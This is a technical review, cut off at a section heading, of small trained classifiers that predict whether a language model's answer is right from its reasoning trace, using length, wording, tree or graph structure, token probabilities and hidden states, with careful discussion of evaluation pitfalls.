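# Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct from its reasoning: small trained classifiers compared with checks on the output

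## What is a correctness classifier, and what is it compared with?

A correctness classifier is a small statistical model that estimates whether a language model's answer is right. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and on a hard problem it usually writes out some working before it answers. A reasoning trace is everything the model generates on the way to one answer to one problem. The classifier converts measurements of the trace into a number between 0 and 1, which the user can read, with some care, as the probability that the final answer is right. It does not need the correct answer to do this, which makes it useful because most questions people ask language models have no answer key.

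In one problem from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school maths word problems, Travis has 10,000 apples, fits 50 in each box and sells each box for $35, and the task is to find how much he takes home. A good solution divides 10,000 by 50 to get 200 boxes, then multiplies by 35 to get $7,000. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, writes that solution, each of its 32 layers computes a hidden state for each token, which is a vector of 4,096 numbers. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski et al., 2025) describes LiLaVe, a classifier that takes the hidden states of five layers at the last sixteen tokens, scores each of these eighty vectors between 0 and 1, and averages the scores. LiLaVe does not redo the arithmetic but relies on a pattern in a few thousand earlier answers, where some kinds of hidden states tended to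 accompany right answers and others wrong ones.

### Building one

Building a classifier requires traces with both right and wrong answers. Piotrowski and colleagues sampled 5,000 answers for each set of problems they trained on, at several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero it always chooses the most probable one, and at higher values it sometimes chooses less probable ones. On GSM8K, the classifiers did better when their training answers were sampled at higher temperatures. Piotrowski and colleagues suspect this is because the same question then yields both right and wrong answers.

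Every trace then needs a correctness label, the right-or-wrong mark that the classifier will learn to predict. For a word problem, a script compares the final number with an answer key. For coding tasks, the label can come from running the code, as in *Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026). A simple pattern match can reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2, so Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues had GPT-5 recheck each answer that failed the match in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026). The label covers only the final answer, which can be right even when the working is invalid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the working was invalid for 0.5% of right answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23.

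Next, a program turns each trace into features, a fixed-length list of numbers. These can come from the text, the token probabilities or the model's internal states. Fang and colleagues worked mainly from the text. They had other language models arrange the segments of each trace into a tree, then recorded the tree's depth and branching, how often the trace backtracked and how varied its vocabulary was.

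Grünefeld and colleagues started from token probabilities. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The entropy of those probabilities, −Σ p log p, is low when one token has most of the probability and high when it is spread over many. Computing the entropy at each token of the trace gives a curve. The team used three such measures of uncertainty (one of them also needs gradients from inside the model) and applied each to the next token and to the eventual answer, which gives six curves. They then reduced a trace of any length to thirty numbers, five per curve: the averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of a straight line fitted to the curve, and how well that line fits.

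LiLaVe is a probe, meaning a correctness classifier that takes hidden states as input. Probes tend to have far wider rows. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, averaged hidden states over the tokens of each trace and joined the averages from twelve points in the model into a row of 24,576 numbers. Because there were only 680 GSM8K answers, Kirin compressed the rows before training on them.

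Researchers train the classifier on part of the data and test it on the rest, and they have to keep all the answers to one problem in the same part. Otherwise the classifier can score well by recognising problems it saw in training. Kirin reports that random splits in earlier work on the same model put rows closely related to the test rows into training, which inflated the results. Splitting by question may still not be enough. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) points to a dataset with several questions about each scientist, where an ordinary split lets a probe learn patterns specific to a person. Leakage can also lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the examples came in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels, and a random split gave a held-out accuracy of 0.244, well below guessing, while a split by example gave 0.56. A held-out accuracy figure therefore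 means little unless the reader knows how the data was split.

### The classifiers and their cost

Four types do most of the work. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d))

Here the x's are the features, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A random forest trains many decision trees on random portions of the data and averages their predictions. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, and each new tree corrects some of the remaining error. A small neural network passes the features through a few layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step in between, so it can pick up combinations of features that logistic regression misses.

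No type of classifier is best in every setting. On GSM8K hidden states, Piotrowski and colleagues found that boosted trees did better than logistic regression and two small neural networks, though they tuned the networks only lightly. Grünefeld and colleagues, using thirty features instead of 4,096, found that logistic regression did better than boosted trees in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset, mostly by small margins.

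These classifiers all need much less compute than a second language model. The usual alternative is an outcome reward model, a full language model fine-tuned to score whether a complete answer is correct. Piotrowski and colleagues found that one took nearly 20 minutes to score 1,319 GSM8K answers on a data-centre GPU. LiLaVe took about 3.4 seconds on a laptop CPU, with the hidden states already saved to disk. It also used only 5,000 training answers per set of problems, while the reward models used more than 250,000.

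That comparison somewhat overstates the classifier's advantage, because the language model that writes the answers has to run in either case. With that step included, the team puts the speed-up at no more than a factor of two. Computing the features can also take more compute than running the classifier. The trees of Fang and colleagues need a language model to process every trace, and the answer-directed measures of Grünefeld and colleagues need an extra forward and backward pass through the model at each step.

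### Early history

The idea took shape in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which released GSM8K and trained much larger classifiers, called verifiers, for it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second GPT-3 model to predict the label. At test time, the verifier scored 100 new solutions to each problem and they kept the one with the highest score, a procedure now called best-of-n. The gain was about what they would have expected from a model thirty times larger. Their verifier was usually as big as the model that wrote the solutions, so its direct successor is the outcome reward model rather than the small classifier. But they also found that a verifier much smaller than the generator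 still worked well, and took this as a hint that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) prompted models of up to 52 billion parameters to judge whether their own proposed answers were true, and used the probability of the reply "True" as a score. They also fine-tuned models to predict the chance of answering a question correctly from the question alone, using 30 sampled answers per question as the training signal. They noted that such a predictor might learn only how hard a question is in general. The same concern applies to classifiers that also see an answer.

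Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced the small classifier on hidden states in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They fed 6,084 short statements on six topics to a language model, recorded its hidden states, and trained a neural network to tell the true statements from the false. The network had about 1.1 million weights, compared with about 7 billion in the language models. To make sure that it was not just learning a topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. With equal numbers of true and false statements, average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA 2 7B. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. These were single statements without reasoning, but the method is still in use. *LUMOS* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions, using the layer that best separates true from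 false on held-out data.

### The checks it competes with

Most alternatives to a correctness classifier use only the model's output, and they differ most in whether they can test it against an external standard of correctness. A reference check can, by comparing the answer with a key, running unit tests on a program (short tests of whether the code behaves as it should), or running a proof through a proof checker. Reference checks also supply the labels for training a correctness classifier, so the classifier is in effect an attempt to predict their results on problems where no such check exists.

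The other output-based checks don't have access to the correct answer. One method is to ask the model how sure it is; Piotrowski and colleagues had it rate its confidence from 1 to 10. Another is to add up the log-probabilities of the last few tokens, assuming that a model tends to be right when it assigns high probability to what it writes. A third, majority voting, is to sample several answers to the same question and return the most common one. An outcome reward model is also an output-based check in that it works from the text of the answer, but it needs a great deal of training first.

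Trained classifiers and output checks overlap. A classifier on token probabilities uses the same numbers as a plain probability check, but is fitted to labelled traces. When a probe on the hidden states predicts correctness better than the model's stated confidence, the hidden states may hold more information than the output, or the probe may just have benefited from training on several thousand labelled examples of the same kind of problem. A fair comparison requires training a classifier on the output features with the same examples.

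### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of the classifier's predictions that are correct. The base rate is the share of all the language model's answers that are correct, and it affects almost every other figure. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, and a classifier flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
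| Flagged | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Accepted | 720 | 20 | 740 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 flagged answers, 80 (31%) are wrong, so a flagged answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. Of the 740 accepted answers, 97.3% are right, compared with 90% of all the answers. The classifier works well for someone who can discard or recheck about a quarter of the answers, because only 20 of the original 100 errors remain among those it accepts. But its accuracy is only 80%, lower than the 90% one would get by declaring every answer right.

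If the base rate drops to 50% and the classifier doesn't change, it flags 400 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Then 80% of the answers it flags are wrong, and 80% of those it accepts are right. The base rate also depends on the experimental set-up. In one of Kirin's GSM8K runs, 60.6% of answers counted as right under a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could extract counted as right.

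Flagging requires a cutoff, the score below which an answer counts as suspect. A higher cutoff catches more wrong answers but also flags more right ones. A cutoff of 0.5 can be a poor choice. When Azaria and Mitchell tried their classifier on sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, it classified about 70% of them as true, although fewer than half were. They used 30% of the sentences to find a better cutoff, which was about 0.88 for the 28th layer. Accuracy on the remaining sentences was then 0.71, compared with 0.64 on the full set at 0.5. Only about 170 sentences remained, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

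AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a cutoff, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the classifier in the table output only "flag" or "accept", its AUROC would be 0.80 at either base rate. The comparison normally mixes answers to different questions, so a classifier can get a high AUROC by recognising easy questions. Some researchers therefore also report a within-question AUROC, which compares only right and wrong answers to the same question.

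AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. Halving every score would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but make the probabilities badly wrong. To measure calibration, Kadavath and colleagues sorted predictions into ten equal groups and averaged the gap between the predicted and actual rates in each. They also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, which is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.25 for always predicting 50%. One of their predictors, trained only on trivia, ranked arithmetic questions well but gave poor probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.928 and a Brier score of 0.194. After training on arithmetic and other tasks as well, the AUROC rose modestly to 0.987, while the Brier score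 fell to 0.042.

The reliability of these figures depends more on the number of answers of the rarer kind, right or wrong, than on the total number of answers. On a set of logic puzzles, Kirin found that hidden states added 0.141 to the AUROC of simpler features, but the test data held only about 19 wrong answers, and the 95% interval for that gain ran from 0.004 to 0.290. Right answers can also be scarce. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, solved only about 5% of the competition problems in the MATH collection, and LiLaVe's AUROC there was 0.53, barely above guessing, compared with 0.88 with Llama 3.1 8B. Piotrowski and colleagues attribute the low score to a shortage of right answers to train on.

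## Can the wording and structure of a reasoning trace predict whether its answer is right?

The wording and structure of a reasoning trace can predict moderately well whether its answer is right. Models tend to write more when they are going to be wrong, so trace length alone is a useful predictor. Classifiers that also use the wording, or how the steps depend on one another, are usually a few percentage points more accurate. Some published figures are less impressive than they look, because always guessing the more common outcome would have scored as high.

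### Length and hedging

*U-Space* (2026) pooled traces from three models and found that, on all four benchmarks, the median length of traces that led to wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times that of traces that led to right ones. The lengths of the two groups overlapped considerably, so length is more informative about a large batch of answers than about any single answer.

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, measured how well length alone separates correct answers from incorrect ones. This method only counts tokens, so it needs no training. They tested six reasoning models (models trained to reason at length in writing before answering) on ten sets of mostly knowledge and multiple-choice questions. For one of them, OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.62 on a set of graduate-level questions to 0.81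 on trivia.

It is less clear why length should predict failure. Harder problems need more steps and also produce more errors, so length might just reflect difficulty. To test this, the team took 10,000 maths problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty and found that length still predicted failure better than chance within each level. This doesn't quite rule out difficulty as the explanation, since problems at the same level can still vary in difficulty.

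The training method may also help explain why wrong answers tend to be longer. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for reasoning models, divides the learning signal from each response by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than a short one. Devic and colleagues trained a small model with and without this division. With it, right answers to trivia questions averaged 795 characters and wrong ones 2,846. Without it, the averages were 1,003 and 1,314. The division seems to widen the gap, but some gap remains without it.

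Their preferred explanation is that a long trace is one in which the model kept reaching points where it could have gone another way. They call the words at these points forking tokens. These are words such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model's next-token entropy tends to be high. In the reasoning models, the number of forking tokens in a trace correlated strongly with its length (the median rank correlation was above 0.8). Counting the 50 highest-entropy tokens ranked OpenThinker2's answers about as well as length did, with an average AUROC of 0.74. Counting a single word, usually "maybe", gave 0.72, though the team picked the best word for each dataset after seeing the results.

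Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, interprets the same correlation the opposite way. Counting hedges in the traces of Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, gave an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi subtracted the part of the count that length predicts, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. For this model and benchmark, then, a count of hedges added nothing to a count of tokens. Hedging could still be relevant, because the subtraction would also remove the signal if hedging were what made the traces long.

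In other work, some wording is still associated with correctness after adjusting for length, but the pattern varies by task. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong traces while holding length, model and item constant. On H-ARC, a set of visual grid puzzles, wrong traces had more hedges per thousand characters. On Cortes, a second set of tasks, hedging did not differ significantly, but wrong traces repeated themselves more. A varied vocabulary was associated with wrong answers on H-ARC and right answers on Cortes. *SELFDOUBT* proposes using the ratio of hedges to explicit self-checks instead of a plain count of hedges, on the idea that a doubt matters less if the model then checks its work.

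Researchers also disagree about which models' correctness can be predicted from the length of the trace. Devic and colleagues found length useful only after reasoning training. On MATH-500, however, Althoubi found no difference, with average AUROCs of 0.872 for models in reasoning mode and 0.878 for the rest, and the best score came from Gemma 3 27B, which has had no reasoning training. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the format of the answers. The AUROC for length ran from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths, where the amount of working varies widely, and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, which covers the whole range that Devic and colleagues reported. This explanation seems plausible, and it means that the AUROC for length on one benchmark is a poor guide to the AUROC on another.

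A trace's structure sometimes predicts failure for a purely mechanical reason. On hard programming tasks, Fang and colleagues often saw models repeat the same few sentences until they ran out of tokens. Such a trace is very long and never reaches an answer. Any classifier that uses length will detect it, but so would a check for whether the model finished.

### Thought-trees

Fang and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to predict correctness from the text of the trace rather than just its length. They tested two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller QwQ-32B, on three kinds of programming task. In CRUXEval, the model predicts what a short Python function will return. In SAFIM, it fills in a missing block of code, and in CodeLingua, it translates a program into another language. To make harder tasks that were unlikely to be in the models' training data, the team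 chained two or three programs together so that the output of one became the input of the next.

The first step in turning a trace into a tree is to split it into segments, using fixed rules based on words such as "wait" and "alternatively", sentence length and the edges of code snippets. A language model then labels each segment as analysing the code, simulating its execution, proposing tests, fixing bugs, mapping one programming language to another, planning, or containing no real reasoning. Finally, a language model attaches each segment, in order, to an earlier one as a continuation, a contrast or a rephrasing. The tree would be one long branch if the trace goes straight through to its answer, and wide and shallow if it keeps starting afresh.

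From this the team computed 54 features, ten from the tree and 44 from the text and the labels. They include the depth, branching, backtracking and vocabulary mentioned earlier, as well as word count, the ratio of code to prose, how often questions appear, and the share of the trace that each kind of segment takes up. The classifier is a random forest of 50 decision trees. The team trained it on 80% of the single tasks, then tested it on held-out single tasks and on the chains of two and three.

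Only the random forest takes little compute to run. One published example, a three-part SAFIM task, has 65 segments. Labelling and placing them one at a time would take about 130 language model calls, and each placement call has to include the tree built so far.

The classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. The table below compares it with the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome, calculated from how often each model solved the tasks. The guessing figures are approximate because they use success rates for whole benchmarks rather than the held-out subsets and, for CodeLingua, assume equal numbers of tasks in each of its three language pairs.

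| Tasks | R1: commoner outcome | R1: classifier | QwQ: commoner outcome | QwQ: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, single | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| CRUXEval, two parts | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| CRUXEval, three parts | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| SAFIM, single | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| SAFIM, two parts | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| SAFIM, three parts | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
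| CodeLingua, single | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| CodeLingua, two parts | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| CodeLingua, three parts | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

In eight of the eighteen comparisons, the classifier did worse than always guessing the more common outcome. R1 solved 94% of the single CRUXEval tasks, so calling every answer right would score about 0.94, but the classifier scored 0.88. R1 failed 83% of the two-part SAFIM tasks, so the classifier's score of 0.83 there only matches calling every answer wrong. The classifier's clearest success was on QwQ's answers to single SAFIM tasks, where it was right 79% of the time. QwQ solved 49% of those tasks, so a guess would be right about half the time.

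This is a somewhat strict test for the chained tasks, because someone who had seen only single tasks would not know which outcome to guess. R1's success rate on SAFIM dropped from 69% on single tasks to 17% on chains of two. A classifier that still predicted success most of the time would have scored far below 0.83, so this one must have detected that the new traces looked more like failures. Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether the classifier ranks answers usefully.

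On CodeLingua, the kind of task may explain most of the random forest's score. QwQ solved 84% of single Java-to-C translations, 66% of Python-to-C and 42% of Java-to-Fortran. A rule that ignored the trace and predicted success whenever the target was C and failure whenever it was Fortran would score about 0.69 on single tasks, 0.68 on chains of two and 0.63 on chains of three, assuming equal numbers of each language pair. The random forest scored 0.68, 0.68 and 0.65. One of its features records whether the task involves Fortran, and for R1 this was the third most important feature there.

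Fang and colleagues also trained a forest on a pooled sample of all three benchmarks and all three difficulty levels. For R1's single CRUXEval tasks, its accuracy was 0.94, but its F1 score on wrong answers was 0.00. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the classifier flags, so a score of zero means it caught essentially none of the wrong answers.

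Pooled training did much better on QwQ's three-part translations, where accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.88, with an F1 of 0.88 for both right and wrong answers. This gain is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that adding chained tasks to the training data brings no substantial improvement. Some of the gain could come from overlap, since the chained tasks reuse the single programs. Even so, it suggests that traces of harder tasks contain information that a classifier trained on easy ones misses.

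The team then had the model retry wrong answers, with a note in the prompt about patterns common in failed traces. For R1, this fixed 16 of 20 single CRUXEval tasks and 47 of 119 single SAFIM tasks. For QwQ, it fixed 13 of 332 three-part SAFIM tasks. The team retried only traces that it already knew were wrong and that had an unusual value on at least one key feature, so no right answer was at risk. The figures therefore do not measure what the classifier would achieve in use. They also do not separate the effect of the note from the effect of a second attempt.

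Much of the forest's accuracy here also comes from length, which was the most important feature on SAFIM for both models. But a forest with only the nine length features did much worse than the full one on QwQ's chained SAFIM tasks, and removing the ten tree features lowered accuracy for R1 on SAFIM. Accuracy levelled off once the forest had 10 to 20 randomly chosen features, so most of the features overlap heavily.

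### What structure adds to length

A random forest receives only a few summary figures about each tree. Three other studies gave the whole tree or graph to a graph neural network, which starts with a list of numbers for each step of the trace. The network repeatedly updates each list using the lists of linked steps, with learned weights that give some links more influence than others. It then combines all the lists into one and computes a prediction from that.

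*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LCoT2Tree, a method that turns a reasoning trace into a tree. DeepSeek-V3 first writes a sketch of the main steps of the solution. Simple rules split the trace into thoughts at phrases such as "Let me verify". DeepSeek-V3 then matches each thought to one or more steps in the sketch, and labels it as continuing the previous thought, exploring, backtracking or verifying. The sketch determines the depth of the tree. A thought that moves on to a later step goes below the previous thought. If the trace has reached step 3 and goes back to step 1, the program returns to the top of the tree and starts a new branch.

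The team collected 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers from each of five models on each of four benchmarks. Guessing therefore scores 50%, which makes the accuracies much easier to interpret than those for the thought-trees. Averaged over the benchmarks, a logistic regression on length alone scored between 67% and 72%, depending on the model. The tree classifier added 3.9 to 8.3 points, or 5.6 on average.

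The gain was largest where length was least informative. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions on many subjects, length scored 55% to 64% and the tree added 7 to 15 points. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, length already scored 76% to 85%, and the tree never added more than 1.8 points. The main version of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, has only 448 questions, so 2,000 answers must include several to the same question. Jiang and colleagues describe dividing the answers, not the questions, between training and testing, so the classifier may have gained something from being tested on questions it had seen in training.

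A tree cannot represent a step that draws on several earlier ones, so *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph, built with a method called CoT2Graph. For every pair of steps in a trace, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies whether the later step follows from the earlier one, uses it as background, comments on it, reflects on the reasoning, repeats it or is unrelated to it. The model also rates the strength of the link from 0 to 10. The program merges steps that repeat each other. The network then receives the position of each step, its number of links, and the type and strength of each link, but none of the text.

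On GPQA, CoT2Graph predicted correctness with 70.5%, 65.4% and 64.8% accuracy for three models. This was 3.4 to 7.8 points better than length alone, and 1.8 to 2.5 points better than LCoT2Tree on the same traces. The advantage over length looks real, but the advantage over LCoT2Tree may be noise. Each test set had 100 traces, and over eleven random splits of the first model's data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points for CoT2Graph and 2.8 for LCoT2Tree. Hiding just the "follows from" type of link from the network lowered its accuracy to 63.0%, while hiding all the types lowered it only to 66.1%, which also suggests noise. Banfi and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers only in the training data, so always guessing the more common outcome could score above 50% on the test sets.

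To avoid calling a large language model for every trace, Jaulmes and Alam (2026), in *LCoT-GV*, linked the steps with a much smaller model that judges whether one passage implies or contradicts another. They linked each new step to up to three earlier passages that seem to imply it and up to two that seem to contradict it. Their network also receives an embedding of each step, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The table gives the accuracies for QwQ-32B, in per cent.

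| Classifier | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 75.8 | 62.1 | 78.3 | 58.0 |
| LCoT2Tree | 77.6 | 68.6 | 80.1 | 72.6 |
| LCoT-GV | 70.6 | 79.9 | 88.8 | 72.4 |

LCoT-GV was 10 to 18 points more accurate than predicting from length on three of the benchmarks and 5 points less accurate on MATH. The comparison is rough, because Jaulmes and Alam copied the first two rows from the earlier paper, which used different traces. They also report that LCoT-GV averaged 76.6% over two models, against 74.7% for LCoT2Tree, but the LCoT2Tree average includes a fifth test on pooled data. Over the same four benchmarks, LCoT2Tree averaged 75.6%, so the lead is one point.

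LCoT-GV's success may also owe little to structure. When Jaulmes and Alam replaced the embeddings with purely structural numbers, such as how many links each step had, accuracy fell to between 41% and 57% on MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which is about chance. It stayed well above chance only on LiveCodeBench, at 66% to 70%. Most of the method's predictive power therefore came from the content of the steps. Jaulmes and Alam attribute the weak results on MATH to the linking model, which handles mathematical language poorly. Embeddings may also help the network recognise questions it saw in training. GPQA and LiveCodeBench, where the method did best, have far fewer questions than the other two benchmarks, so the same question is more likely to appear in both training and testing.

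Banfi and colleagues got the opposite result. Adding embeddings to CoT2Graph lowered its accuracy from 70.5% to 64.8%. One likely reason is that what the paper calls structure already includes information about content, because CoT2Graph uses a second language model, Llama, to label whether one step follows from another based on the text of both. A few hundred training traces may also be too few for a network to make good use of embeddings.

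All of this takes much more computation than counting tokens. In the CoT2Graph study, GPQA traces averaged 62 steps, which makes about 1,900 pairs of steps to judge, and annotating each trace took 2.3 minutes on a consumer GPU. LCoT-GV's graphs took up to three minutes each on an older data-centre GPU. The CoT2Graph network that makes the final prediction has fewer than 15,000 weights and takes almost no time to run.

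### Which habits go with right answers

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, studied which kinds of step follow one another. Their categories come from Alan Schoenfeld, who in the 1980s studied recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved maths problems. GPT-5 labelled each sentence of a trace as reading the problem, analysing it, planning, exploring, implementing, verifying, monitoring progress or giving the answer. Exploring means trying out ideas tentatively, and monitoring covers remarks on how the work is going, such as that it is getting confusing. GPT-5's labels matched those of human annotators on 86% of about 7,000 sentences.

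For 500 traces from five reasoning models on olympiad-level problems, the team computed the share of each category, the frequency of each of the 64 possible transitions from one category to the next, and three measures of length. They then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. A positive weight means the feature is associated with correct answers.

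The share of the trace spent exploring had the largest weight (−0.54), and more exploring went with failure. What the model did after exploring also mattered. Moving to monitoring (+0.41) or fresh analysis (+0.31) went with success, while moving straight to verifying (−0.45) or an answer (−0.41) went with failure. Li and colleagues suggest that verification does little good when the model has not yet settled on a clear idea to verify. Verifying after giving an answer went with success (+0.22), while breaking off a calculation to reread the problem went with failure (−0.32). Total length also had a negative weight (−0.36), even with all the other features included.

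These weights describe associations in a small sample. The regression used 75 features and 500 traces, about five for each of only 100 problems. Hard problems probably make a model both explore more and fail more often. The regression cannot separate this effect from any harm done by exploring, so it does not show that a model would do better if it explored less.

The other studies found some similar patterns. Jiang and colleagues examined the parts of each tree that most influenced their network's prediction of failure. They found that some traces branched too much and others too little, including some that skipped intermediate steps. In CoT2Graph, when the network correctly predicted a right answer, the most weight fell on the first fifth or quarter of the trace, where the model sets up the problem and plans. For wrong answers, the weight shifted to the middle, especially to steps meant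 to combine many earlier ones at once.

The same reasoning habit can predict a right answer on one task and a wrong answer on another. In the study by Fang and colleagues, a lot of high-level planning predicted failure when QwQ was translating programs. Segments that analysed the code were associated with right answers on CRUXEval but with wrong ones on CodeLingua, where the models seemed to get stuck describing the source program instead of translating it. A classifier that learns to rely on such habits in one kind of task could easily make wrong predictions on another.

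Structure also helps very little in finding mistakes within a step. Banfi and colleagues trained a similar network to judge individual steps from the graph. It identified about two thirds of the redundant steps, but only 7% to 8% of those that GPT-5 Mini had marked as containing an error or unsupported claim. A model can misread the question or make a multiplication error and then continue in an orderly way, and the resulting graph will look like that of a good solution. Jiang and colleagues found such cases, and also the reverse, where a model reached the right answer by guessing or by trying every option. They expect structure to become less useful as models learn to write more orderly traces. All the models in the tree and graph studies date from 2025 or earlier, so this may already have begun. For some commercial models, developers show users only the final response, so a classifier of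 this kind has no trace to work on.

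## What do token probabilities along the trace reveal?

Token probabilities show where a language model was uncertain as it wrote, and models tend to be more uncertain in traces that end in a wrong answer. *TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models on five maths benchmarks. The average log-probability of a trace's tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.67. A small classifier that also used how the probabilities changed along the trace reached 0.79, though some of that gain may arise because these changes indirectly measure trace length.

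### From probabilities to a curve

Each point on the entropy curve described earlier is a sum over the next-token probabilities, here in bits:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose a model working on the apple problem has written "10,000 ÷ 50 =" and assigns probability 0.98 to "200" and 0.01 to each of two other tokens. The entropy is 0.16 bits. If it assigns the three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 instead, the entropy is 1.57 bits.

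Entropy alone can mislead because it includes the long tail of improbable tokens. If one token has probability 0.95 and 49,999 others share the remaining 0.05 equally, the model is nearly certain, yet the entropy is 1.07 bits, slightly more than the 1 bit for an even split between two tokens. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore added a second measure, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model chose. It is about 0.05 in the first case and 0.25, its maximum, in the second.

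Their third measure is the squared length of the gradient of p with respect to all the model's weights, which is large when a slight change in the weights would change p a lot. They use it to estimate how well the training data supports a prediction.

### The uncertainty-profile study

The study used five small models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and each answered GSM8K and ProntoQA, a set of short logic problems, at temperature zero. Grünefeld and colleagues reduced the six curves for each trace, three for the next token and three for the eventual answer, to the thirty numbers described earlier. They tested the classifiers by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the traces into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four.

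The table gives the average AUROCs. Self-Certainty is an untrained score that averages how far each next-token distribution is from uniform.

| Model | GSM8K: logistic | GSM8K: boosted trees | GSM8K: Self-Certainty | ProntoQA: logistic | ProntoQA: boosted trees | ProntoQA: Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.533 | 0.549 |
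| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.787 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.476 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.775 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.639 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.665 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.551 | 0.611 |

On GSM8K, logistic regression averaged 0.77 and Self-Certainty 0.64. Logistic regression's advantage was largest for Llama 3.1, where Self-Certainty did no better than guessing, and it had no advantage for Qwen 3. On ProntoQA, the profile worked well only for Llama 3.1 and was close to guessing for two of the models.

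Grünefeld and colleagues split the traces into folds at random, balancing only the share of right answers. No problem could appear in both training and testing, because each model wrote just one trace per problem at temperature zero. But with only one trace per problem, they could not compute a within-question AUROC, so the classifiers may partly be detecting easy questions.

Most of the predictive power comes from the next-token curves. Leaving out the curves for the eventual answer, which need the extra passes through the model, lowered the average AUROC of logistic regression by only 0.01 on GSM8K and made no difference on ProntoQA. A classifier given only five numbers from the next-token entropy curve had an average AUROC of 0.72 on GSM8K. For Llama 3.1 on ProntoQA, the same five numbers gave an AUROC of 0.811, slightly better than all thirty.

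A useful prediction doesn't always need the whole trace. With only the first 300 tokens, the best AUROC on GSM8K was 0.801, compared with 0.807 for complete traces. How much of a trace 300 tokens covers depends on the model. The GSM8K traces of Yu and colleagues averaged about 1,800 tokens, but the model Kirin studied solved most of its GSM8K problems within 224 tokens, so 300 tokens may cover its whole trace.

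### What the curves look like

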